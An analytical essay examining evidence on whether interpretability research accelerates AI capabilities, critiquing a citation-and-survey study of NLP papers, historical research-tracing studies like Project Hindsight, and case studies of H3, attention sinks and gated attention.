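The team started from papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, from 2018 to 2023. Since 2020 both conferences have had an "interpretability and analysis" track, which grew from 90 papers that year to 160 in 2023. The study's definition of interpretability covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, including their limitations and robustness. "Interpretability papers" here therefore means something close to understanding-oriented research in general, and "outside papers" are all the others.

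The team then added every paper that cited the conference papers or appeared in their reference lists, which gave 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Most had no conference track, so the team trained a classifier to guess one from the title and abstract. Across all tracks, its F1 score was 0.61 out of 1. This score combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) with sensitivity (the share of each track's papers that it finds). The classifier did better at separating interpretability from other research, with 78.1% accuracy on 105 papers that survey respondents had suggested and 87.8% on 556 papers that two of the researchers had labeled by hand.

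The published figures for the 556 papers are inconsistent. Mosbach and colleagues report that 506 of them were outside papers and that the classifier had perfect precision but a sensitivity of only 42%. It would then have made 29 errors, by missing 58% of the other 50 papers, but its 87.8% accuracy means it made 68. Either of two mistakes in the reporting would explain the figures. If precision and sensitivity were swapped, the classifier put 68 outside papers in the interpretability group, which would hide some of the field's influence on outsiders. If 506 is the number of papers that the classifier labeled as outside, 68 of those were really interpretability papers, which would exaggerate that influence.

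### Citation counts and bridges

The simplest comparison uses the citation success index, which Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, devised for comparing journals. It is the probability that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B, with ties counting half:

index = P(a > b) + ½ P(a = b)

In 2023, interpretability papers scored 57.1% against machine translation papers, and only the ethics and large language model tracks scored higher. This is a small advantage. Milojević and colleagues found 56% for *Nature* against *Science*, and about 70% for a journal whose articles average twice as many citations as another's.

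The index ignores how many more citations one paper has than another. If three papers have 0, 4 and 90 citations and three others have 1, 4 and 5, the index is exactly 50%, although the first group has more than nine times as many citations in total. The index therefore describes the typical paper well but is a poor measure of acceleration, because a few discoveries may account for most of the effect. A field that produced one result as useful as Chinchilla and a hundred rarely cited papers would still score low.

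Mosbach and colleagues also counted how many citations came from outside the field. Among papers whose tracks are known, so the classifier's errors don't affect the count, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations. Of these, 846 came from other interpretability papers and 1,437 (63%) came from outside. But interpretability made up only 477 of the roughly 7,000 papers with a track, or 7%, so about 93% of the citations would come from outside if authors cited papers regardless of subject. The team's own comparison puts interpretability near the middle of the tracks, about as inward-looking as the rest of NLP.

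The differences between tracks are more informative. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references from the track on large language models and 1.3% of those from the track on sentiment analysis, which classifies text by the opinion it expresses. So the researchers closest to building general-purpose models cited interpretability much more than those working on an older, narrower task.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest citation chains between other papers. For each pair of papers s and t, it takes the share of the shortest chains that run through paper v, and then averages over all pairs:

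centrality of v = average of (shortest chains from s to t through v) / (all shortest chains from s to t)

The median betweenness centrality for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language model track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Mosbach and colleagues take this as evidence that the field is central to NLP. *"Betweenness Centrality" as an Indicator of the "Interdisciplinarity" of Scientific Journals* (Leydesdorff, 2009) found that the measure indicates interdisciplinarity only within a local group of journals and after a correction for size, because large journals otherwise dominate. Popularity doesn't fully explain the interpretability result, since the correlation between centrality and citation counts was only 0.328.

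A study that tests the same model on translation, summarisation and question answering connects the literatures on those three tasks, even if nobody builds on its findings. Analysis papers often cover several tasks in this way, so their high centrality in the citation network is weak evidence that they help engineers.

### Papers that built on interpretability

Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that supplied the citation data, flags some citations as "highly influential". The method comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* by Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), who labelled 465 citations between NLP papers and found that 14.6% were important, meaning the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. They trained a classifier on clues such as how often and in which sections a paper mentions the earlier work, whether it contains phrases like "we follow", and whether the two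 papers share an author. At a setting where it found 90% of the important citations, 65% of the citations it picked out were important.

Mosbach and colleagues collected 456 outside papers with a highly influential citation to one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Two of the researchers coded each paper's themes from its title and abstract, and found that more than 33% proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues call these papers concrete counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't influence improvements to models.

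The papers are good candidates for supporting the existence claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the flag was correct 65% of the time here too, about 160 of the 456 papers neither used nor extended the interpretability work. If the classifier also mislabeled 68 interpretability papers as outside papers, and all of them were in this group, the share with new methods could be from 21% to 39%. Under the same coding, 32% of the 50 most cited outside papers had new methods, so a third may be the normal rate in NLP.

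What the new methods took from the earlier work also matters. One group of papers proposed better ways of using worked examples in a prompt, and cited an analysis of what makes such examples effective. This is the kind of influence the worried side has in mind. Another group proposed ways to reduce social bias in models, and cited datasets that test for stereotypes. The labelling rules described earlier count a dataset as a different kind of contribution from an explanation, and a less biased model isn't necessarily more capable.

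The team then checked the citations in the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. Of these, 22 had a highly influential citation to some interpretability paper and 28 had none. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential outside work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

For the 28 papers this is reasonable, because the flag misses few important citations. The 22 are less certain. One wrongly flagged citation is enough to put a paper in this group, and a long reference list makes such an error more likely. On the other hand, ranking papers by total citations favours older ones. The team's examples include HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset from 2018, and BART, a language model that appeared at ACL in 2020. When they were developed, there was little interpretability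 research on modern language models to draw on. A fairer test would rank papers within each year. It would also count how many of the top 50 drew on another field, such as machine translation, because without such a comparison nobody can tell whether 22 out of 50 is a lot.

Authors may also fail to cite some of the work they draw on. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns that researchers may stop citing a method once it is well known, or cite only the software that implements it.

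### What researchers believed

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. It offers some evidence on the diffuse influence that Olah's admirers claimed:

| Effect on the respondent's own work | Works on interpretability | Works on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
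| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine respondents (6.5%) said that interpretability didn't affect their work at all. Even the typical respondent from outside the field reported using its concepts "sometimes". So the concepts spread, at least among respondents, but the answers don't show whether anyone built a better model because of them.

Respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey rated interpretability as less important for engineering large language models than for any of the other four areas in the survey. For engineering, 31% called it "not important" and 47% "somewhat important", which leaves about 22% for "very important". By comparison, 63% called it very important for work on reasoning and factual knowledge, and 72% for work on bias and other social effects. Still, half of all respondents named improving capabilities as one reason why interpretability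 mattered.

Most survey respondents agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without findings from interpretability and analysis, but not that it would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did.

This pattern is surprising, since one would expect specialists to promote their own field. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may know the field better, and point out that they read many ordinary papers while outsiders may see only the famous ones. In that case both groups could be right, because specialists would be judging the average paper and outsiders the best ones. The marginal claim depends on both kinds of paper, because one more researcher-year will probably produce ordinary papers but has a small chance of producing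 a very important one.

### From "cited" to "faster"

These results fall well short of showing that interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities. An interpretability finding speeds up AI only if engineers use it, the resulting method improves performance, the improvement holds in strong models, and nobody else would have found it soon anyway. The study has evidence about the first condition but very little about the others. It didn't measure how much any of the new methods improved performance, or check whether developers of leading models adopted them.

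The survey comes closer to a counterfactual because respondents judged what would have happened without the research. But they had to imagine the answer, and "slower" could mean by a week or by three years. The researchers left "progress" undefined because they wanted people's own intuitions. Someone who thinks of progress as scientific understanding could strongly agree that it would have been slower, while believing that models would be just as capable today.

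The survey also didn't compare interpretability with other fields, so it addressed something like the marginal claim but not the comparative one. If respondents had been asked the same question about research on dialogue systems, most might have agreed that progress would have been slower without that too. One respondent objected that the questions were absolute rather than relative, since a field can be useful without being the best use of limited time and money.

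The respondents were also an unusual group. The team recruited them through mailing lists, social media and their own networks. The survey's title mentioned the impact of interpretability, so people who care about the subject were more likely to spend twelve minutes on it. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, while 27 people were industry researchers and only one was a practitioner outside research. The 31% figure for engineering is therefore weak evidence about engineers at the leading companies. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 23% to 39%, which doesn't account for bias from who chose to answer.

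The study's timing also limits its findings, because the conference papers end in 2023 and the survey closed before developers released the first reasoning models. Many of the interpretability papers in the study examined models that are now obsolete. The study also leaves out work that first appeared at general machine-learning conferences, on forums or on company websites, unless the conference papers or respondents mentioned it. That excludes much of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that the original dispute was mostly about.

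Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, who worked on the 2024 study, later co-wrote the paper by Orgad and colleagues on actionable interpretability. That paper cites the study as showing that the field's impact is "predominantly conceptual", because most citations don't attribute changes in training, architecture or evaluation to the cited work. The study does find that influential interpretability papers are cited more often for background than for methods. But Semantic Scholar labels a citation's purpose only as background, use of methods or comparison of results, which doesn't show whether an engineer changed anything. A paper might cite the finding that inspired its whole design as background, and cite another paper for methods after only borrowing a test. The conceptual reading is plausible, but the labels don't establish it.

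### Newer studies

Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, tried to supply the missing counterfactual. They used 318,061 papers from AI conferences between 2007 and 2020 and treated the appearance of LIME, a popular tool for explaining a model's predictions, as the start of modern interpretability in 2016. They then compared the change in papers on interpretability with the change in other papers over the same period:

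effect = (after − before, interpretability) − (after − before, other papers)

The average effect was 5.26 for interpretability and 16.35 for deep learning, for which they used 2012 as the starting date. They conclude that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact. However, the deep-learning figures are the same ones they report elsewhere as changes in the number of publications. A topic can grow because it is fashionable, so this comparison measures how quickly researchers took up each topic and provides almost no evidence about whether interpretability improved AI models.

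The subtraction also works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the new topic. For deep learning, Ochiai and Matsuo found that the earlier trends were not parallel in most of the fields they tested. They acknowledge that other developments at the time could have affected the results, and that the comparison papers may also have drawn on the new topic. Their method is a step towards a causal estimate, but it would need a better outcome measure and a change that researchers didn't choose for themselves.

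In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new explanation method, and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect. The second figure is a poor measure of influence because discussing an effect is much easier than producing one.

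Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Debugging models was a goal for 52.9% of them, and 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly. But 44.1% also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their reports of success. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

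### Repeating the study for 2024 to 2026

A repeat should begin with a wider set of papers. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both formally published work and other research outputs, and marks which is which. Its reference list would be a convenient starting point if the analyst also added obscure work, since a survey favours research that people noticed.

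According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models grew. Analysts who rely on citations from safety papers could therefore mistake a change in the subject's popularity for a change in its usefulness. They should report influence per paper and give every paper the same time to collect citations. With a one-year window, a paper from June 2026 can't be included in the results until June 2027.

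A repeat of the study should follow Mosbach and colleagues in checking labels on a subset of papers with known tracks, but it should check the tracks too. They counted EMNLP's 2023 track on "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models" as interpretability, although its name also covers engineering. A repeat should also publish the full table of correct and incorrect labels, which would have made the inconsistency in the 556 papers obvious. A language model could do much of the reading, as it did for Moshkovitz and colleagues, but they checked only 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

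The outside papers should be ones that matter for capabilities. Analysts could take 50 methods that developers of leading open models used, rather than the 50 most cited papers, and look for highly influential citations to interpretability in the papers describing those methods. They would then have to read each flagged passage and record what the engineers took from the earlier work. Repeating this for two or three other fields would provide the missing comparison.

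For the survey, researchers could randomly sample people listed as authors on technical reports about recent models, and publish the response rate. They should define progress as performance on general tasks and ask how many months interpretability has sped it up, allowing zero as an answer. Asking the same question about a field that nobody suspects of speeding up AI would help show how readily respondents credit research in general. Respondents could also name one decision that an interpretability finding changed in the past year, and describe what they would have done without it. Many people who believe that the field speeds up progress may be unable to think of an example, and researchers can check the examples others give against code and dated documents.

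## Tracing individual advances back to the research behind them

Citation counts and surveys describe a whole field at once. Another approach is to take a single advance and work out where its ideas came from. American officials and doctors tried this in the 1960s and 1970s and came to nearly opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

### Weapons, ferrites and heart surgery

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Each team compared a system with its predecessor, listed the new science and technology in it, and traced each item back to "events". An event was the appearance of a new idea together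 with the work that first tested it. In about three months per system, the teams documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would find.

They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected research, which is done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for only 0.3%, or about two events.

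The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, answered with a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It covered five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). The researchers looked as far back as the 1850s, and their history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the events they found were "non-mission" research, meaning that the scientists were seeking knowledge with no particular application in mind.

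Some of this disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only events after 1945, so it covered about 20 years. By its own figures, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If TRACES had ignored everything older than 20 years, the non-mission share of events would have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%, depending on the dates of the development work, but it would still have been far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

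The choice of cases explains part of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Hindsight studied improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what the older versions lacked, so it left out science that both generations relied on. TRACES studied new kinds of innovation and followed each one only until it first appeared, so it left out later engineering. For two of Hindsight's missiles, 41% and 60% of the events happened after development had started. The two studies also defined their categories differently, and TRACES let the team for each innovation classify its own events.

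Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, even the transistor, one of its few events in basic science. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned that the project had not examined the role of basic science. The office doubted that people could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, and suggested that undirected research is useful largely because of what engineers learn from it as students. Tracing events would miss that benefit, just as it would miss whatever AI engineers learn from Olah's tutorials.

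Two American doctors, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, worried that officials would apply Hindsight's lessons to medicine. They took the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and, with the help of experts, chose the key articles behind them. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reports that 62% of the key articles came from basic research, and that 41% had no clinical aim when the scientists did the work. The other 59% had a clinical aim, so at least 21% of the articles must have been both basic and clinically aimed. Under Hindsight's definitions, that work would probably have counted as directed, so the definition of "basic" made a large difference here too.

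Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies, but concluded that the published method wasn't repeatable. They devised their own, surveying specialists to pick five advances and searching publication databases for the research behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic. They caution against reading too much into this result. Because they changed both the medical field and the method, the gap between their 21% and the original study's 62% doesn't show which study was more accurate.

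Long look-back periods are normal in medicine. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, a paper on animal research, cites a study that traced one cancer drug to 433 publications over 46 years. AI engineers use new findings much sooner, but they also use very old ones. A study of AI should therefore report results for several look-back periods, such as two, five and ten years, and with no limit.

### A scoring protocol for AI

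Raters can trace an AI advance by answering four questions about the link between a finding and a design, then recording the size of the gain.

| Question | Weak link | Middling link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the designers credit the finding? | No mention | Background citation or general thanks | Reason given for a specific choice |
| Did it shape the design? | The design came first | The finding came first, with no other evidence | Drafts, code or interviews show that it did |
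| Was another route open? | Others had the same design | Others had the main parts | No sign of one |
| Did a released model use the result? | None | A minor one | A leading one |

The gain should be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, along with the amount of compute at which it was measured. Raters also need an "unknown" option, because companies keep much of their work private. An analyst can then calculate the results twice, once counting every unknown as weak and once counting every unknown as strong.

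Adding up the scores would be a mistake, since generous credit would then make up for a design that nobody used. It is better to turn the answers into three estimates: p, the probability that the finding changed the design; g, the time that the gain is worth; and d, the delay before somebody else would have found the same thing. If progress is otherwise steady and a leading model used the result, then

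expected acceleration ≤ p × min(g, d)

For example, when methods improve sixfold a year, a 1.2-fold gain equals about 37 days of progress. If p is 0.5, the expected acceleration is at most about 18 days if others would have needed three months, and at most five days if they would have needed only ten days. The expected acceleration is zero for a design that no leading model used, directly or through a later design.

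The choice of cases matters as much as the scoring. An analyst who starts from famous successes will find that understanding-oriented research contributed to them, but won't learn how often such research succeeds or how much of AI progress it explains. Measuring the success rate requires a forward sample, in which the analyst picks understanding-oriented papers at random and follows each for a fixed number of years. Estimating the share of progress requires a backward sample, which starts from a list of all the known features of some released models.

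Suppose a field publishes 800 papers that aim to understand AI, and eight of them each lead to an important feature of a leading model. A study that follows a sample of 200 papers forward might include two of these, a success rate of 1% (plausibly anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%). If the leading models have 40 important features, a study that traces those features back to their sources finds that the field supplied 20% of them. Both figures describe the same eight papers, but a sceptic could quote the 1% and a worried person the 20%. If the other 32 features came from 6,400 engineering papers, the success rate for engineering is 0.5%, so a paper that aims to understand AI is twice as likely as an engineering paper to lead to an important feature.

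The Office of Technology Assessment's *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986) warns about using such rates to plan research, because economists' studies measured the average return on all past research and gave little guidance on the return from the next dollar. A forward sample has the same limitation, although comparing papers from different years would at least show whether the rate is rising.

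Tracing forward by asking scientists how their work was used would also miss many uses, because those who do the more basic work seldom know about them. Hindsight's designers worked backward for this reason. An AI study should search code and technical reports as well.

### From induction heads to H3

An induction head repeats what followed the current token earlier in the text. It usually depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The induction head then attends mostly to positions whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at those positions.

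Some researchers wanted to replace attention altogether because its cost grows so quickly with the length of the text. One alternative is the state-space model, which reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory, x, of fixed size:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the input, y is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse than transformers at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

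Fu and colleagues used two artificial tests, chosen because the 2022 induction-heads paper had linked such tasks to learning from a prompt. In the induction test, a special token appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given several pairs, such as "a 2" and "c 4", and then has to complete one of them.

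Two existing state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed H3 to do both. One state-space model in H3 holds the most recent tokens, another can store information for the rest of the text, and H3 compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these models and the input together. For example, if the pair "a 3" appears, the first multiplication stores the 3 long-term because the token before it was "a". When "a" appears again, the last multiplication retrieves the 3.

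The table shows the test scores alongside perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
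| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | – |

H3 fixed the problem that the tests exposed and came close to the transformer on real text. This is good evidence that the finding shaped the design. But the induction test poorly predicted how the two older models would compare on real text. Gated State Spaces scored much lower than S4D on the test and still had slightly better perplexity.

The last column weakens the case further. With two layers of attention, either design became a hybrid that beat the transformer, and the H3 hybrid was only 0.2 better than the Gated State Spaces hybrid. Gated State Spaces had failed the induction test almost completely, but this hardly mattered once the attention layers could do the recall. Anyone who tried a hybrid could therefore have gained most of H3's advantage, even without a theory of induction heads.

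Another route to H3 itself was also partly available. Fu and colleagues describe their layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier variant of attention that needs less compute, and they took the multiplications from it. Associative recall was a much older test than the induction task. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work on memory from 1969 and to machine-learning papers from 2014 and 2016. An engineer who had used only that test would have seen S4D score 86 and Gated State Spaces 78, which is a less striking failure but still a visible one. The induction-heads paper therefore gets the credit if the look-back period is two years, but shares it with earlier work if the period is ten.

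The next design in the line was Hyena, which built on H3. In an acknowledgement quoted in *Interpretability externalities case study*, its designers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, and named the induction-heads paper and two papers on grokking. The credit is unusually strong, but the acknowledgement doesn't identify which choices the research changed, so it counts as a middling link under the protocol.

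Arora and colleagues then trained 17 language models to test these designs, and found that the best attention-free ones were still behind attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text, although these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

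This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had passed the artificial recall tests, but those tests were too easy. They required recalling only one item at a fixed place in the sequence, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas real text often requires several recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test and showed that the attention-free designs needed a wider network as the text got longer, while attention did not. They also built hybrids that applied attention only where a pair of tokens was repeated, which closed 97.4% of the gap. As with Kaplan's scaling rule and Chinchilla, the later study was useful partly because it corrected an impression that earlier understanding-oriented research had helped create.

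That work is connected to today's hybrid models, but the connection is harder to interpret. Tri Dao, who jointly led the work on H3, introduced an architecture called Mamba with Albert Gu in December 2023. Mamba simplifies H3's layer, and Gu and Dao tested it on an induction task. Its main innovation was making the memory's updates depend on the input. Arora and colleagues argued for input-dependence in the same month, so the published version of their analysis can't have been the source of the idea. Several companies have since released models that mix Mamba layers with attention.

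Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, is a different kind of hybrid, in which three quarters of the layers use a component called Gated DeltaNet instead of ordinary attention. The researchers who scaled up DeltaNet, the component's predecessor, had tested it on the harder recall task from *Zoology*. The understanding research supplied a way to check the design, which came from older work on linear attention. A good test can speed up engineering by showing early which ideas will fail, but a rater shouldn't score it as the source of the idea.

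### Attention sinks

Work on attention sinks began with an engineering problem. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* is a history by the developer of StreamingLLM, a method for running language models on very long conversations. In the summer of 2023, the developer was an intern at Meta whose task was to make a model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, worked until the first few tokens of the conversation dropped out, and then the model produced nonsense.

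Plots of the attention in Llama 2, one of Meta's models, suggested why language models failed after a few thousand tokens. Most layers gave a lot of weight to the first few tokens, even when these were as uninformative as "the". The weights in an attention head must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. They usually went to the first tokens, which are called attention sinks. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. With this change, the models kept a stable perplexity over four million tokens, but they still couldn't recall anything that had dropped out of the recent window.

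In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which have a sink built into the attention formula. If sⱼ is a head's score for token j, the token's weight is

weight of j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σ e^(sₖ))

where b is a number that each head learns in training. Suppose there are three tokens and each has a score of 0. Without the extra term, each gets a third of the weight. With b = 3, each gets 4.3%, and the head can ignore nearly everything. MIT HAN Lab reports that OpenAI's documentation credits StreamingLLM for this design.

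The credit is therefore fairly strong, though the people who received it are the ones reporting it, and a widely used model contains the result. The case that the advance depended on this research is weaker. Evan Miller, whom the history also cites, had proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the attention formula so that a head could give little weight to every token. That is the same as OpenAI's formula with b fixed at 0. In StreamingLLM's experiments, Miller's version still needed several initial tokens to stay stable, so letting the model learn the sink was a real improvement, but a small change from Miller's formula.

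Others had noticed the sinks too. In 2019, researchers studying BERT, an earlier language model, found that it paid a surprising amount of attention to punctuation and separator tokens, and suggested that this let a head do nothing. In the same summer as the StreamingLLM work, another group at Meta found that image models used uninformative background patches in a similar way. Two discoveries in one summer suggest that d was short, perhaps a matter of months. The four years between the BERT finding and StreamingLLM also suggest that an explanation can go unused until engineers run into a problem it solves. Similarly, Hindsight found that more than 85% of the technological events came after somebody working on applications had defined the problem.

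The size of the gain is mostly unknown. In a test with two models of 160 million parameters, the one with a purpose-built sink token learned slightly better and needed only that token to stay stable. To measure the gain for gpt-oss, OpenAI would have to train the same model without the sink. StreamingLLM mainly reduced the computing power needed to run long conversations, which compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia apparently found it useful, since they all added it to their software between October 2023 and about February 2024.

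Under the labelling rules, the explanation of why attention sinks form counts as understanding and StreamingLLM counts as engineering. The explanation came only weeks before StreamingLLM, and an engineer produced it to fix a fault. This case gives little reason to worry about publishing interpretability research, because a team with the same fault in its own model would probably have made the same plots.

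### Gated attention

A gate is a learned filter that multiplies a signal by numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in the attention layers of models from Alibaba's Qwen team. If Y is the signal, X is the layer's input and W contains learned weights, the gated signal is

Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They compared more than 30 variants, which put the gate in five different places, shared it between heads or gave each head its own, and added it instead of multiplying. The largest models had 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion were active for each token.

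The best variant put a separate gate on each head's output. It lowered perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter model from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding sub-networks with twice as many parameters as the gate lowered it only to 5.96, so the increase in model size alone doesn't explain the gate's improvement. A simpler version, with one number per head, added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79.

In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate reduced perplexity by between 0.8% and 3.6% at the same learning rate, compared with 4.4% in the larger model. Qiu and colleagues kept the total number of parameters equal in the smaller models, so those tests are fairer. The gate also made training more stable. With a high learning rate and large batches, the model without a gate failed to train, while the gated one did slightly better than before. The total benefit in a large training run could therefore be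 greater than the drop in perplexity alone.

Gating also nearly removed the attention sink, cutting the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. This makes sense, because a head that can close its gate doesn't need to attend to a harmless token.

According to the paper, Qiu and colleagues started by asking what gates contribute to neural networks, not by trying to explain and remove sinks. Gates had been common since the LSTM of 1997, but earlier papers had mixed their effect with that of other changes. One clue was a design that used gates to choose between several versions of an attention head. It kept most of its advantage with only one version to choose from, which suggested that the gate itself was helping.

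That clue counts as understanding, and it led to the search. But the search was a broad comparison, and the explanation for the best-performing option came afterwards. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to the gate adding a non-linear step between two linear ones and setting much of the output close to zero. They then tested the first explanation by trying other ways of adding a non-linear step. They also measured a drop in attention to the first token, but they don't present it as the reason for trying gates.

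Qwen3-Next uses gated attention in the quarter of its layers that don't use Gated DeltaNet, so this design reached a released model within months.

### Do such advances last?

Scored by the protocol, the three cases look like this:

| Question | H3 | Learned sink in gpt-oss | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Strong | Strong, as reported by those credited | Weak |
| Shaped the design | Strong | Middling | Weak: the explanation came after |
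| No other route | Middling | Middling | Weak: gates were common |
| Released model | Middling, through later designs | Strong | Strong |
| Measured gain | 0.2 points of perplexity over a rival hybrid | Unknown | 0.8% to 4.4% lower perplexity |

Of the three cases, the one that most clearly drew on interpretability has the smallest demonstrated advantage. The best-measured gain came from the case that relied least on earlier explanations. These cases were chosen because people talk about them, so they can't establish a general pattern, but they show why the two sides of the dispute can disagree about the same history.

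Potts lists two of the three as successes. He credits induction heads with better state-space models, naming H3 and a later design called BASED. He says that long study of attention sinks and unusually large internal values led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He also lists register tokens, which are extra tokens that image models can use to store information instead of storing it in the background of the image. The sceptic who answered *Interpretability externalities case study* in 2023 knew of no such advance that had lasted as models grew.

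That reply is now out of date if interpretability includes the study of attention sinks, because a 120-billion-parameter model from a leading company uses a learned sink. The reply holds up better for the narrower field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. That field's best candidate for an advance it contributed to is the line of work from induction heads through H3 to Mamba, but the models from that line still in use again use some of the attention that H3 was meant to replace.

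The sceptic had cited the Bitter Lesson as an argument against building human insight into networks. Potts answers that advances based on interpretability don't have to be elaborate, and the cases mostly support him. The learned sink is one number per head and the gate is one multiplication. Neither builds in any knowledge about language, and the model learns when to use each. H3 was more intricate, and its successor simplified it. An interpretability finding therefore seems more likely to last if it removes an obstacle to training than if it leads engineers to build a mechanism by hand.

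Neither Potts nor the sceptic took a sample of cases, however. Potts lists successes without saying how many attempts were made, and ends by urging the field to "book some more concrete wins". The sceptic relied on memory, and conceded that because so few advances last, each case is weak evidence, while a single lasting one could matter a lot. Another commenter on the same post thought that every paper that used interpretability to improve capabilities drew on a single research programme, Anthropic's work on transformers.

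If successes are that concentrated, a simple forward sample could miss them. If one paper out of 500 accounts for the whole effect, a random sample of 100 has an 80% chance of leaving it out, in which case the analyst would conclude that the field had no effect. Analysts can address this by tracing all of the most cited papers and a random sample of the others, then weighting the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the field's papers.

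## Estimating cause and effect from changes in funding and access

Even a complete record of which engineers used which findings would not show how much the research sped up AI. Promising topics attract people who want to understand them and people who want to exploit them, often at the same time. For example, once customers wanted language models that could read long documents, explanations of attention and new designs for it could both have become more common, even if the explanations helped no one design anything.

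Medical research has the same problem. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug whose success may have drawn both public and private money into research on how cells signal to each other. Public funding and private patents would then have risen together even if the funding had no effect. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a topic's promise changes the funding of, or access to, some research but not other research.

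### Luck in the award of grants

Luck plays a large part in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees organised by scientific subject score and rank applications. Institutes organised by disease then compare the ranks from different committees and fund applications in order until the money runs out. Two equally good applications can fall on opposite sides of the funding cutoff because different committees ranked them.

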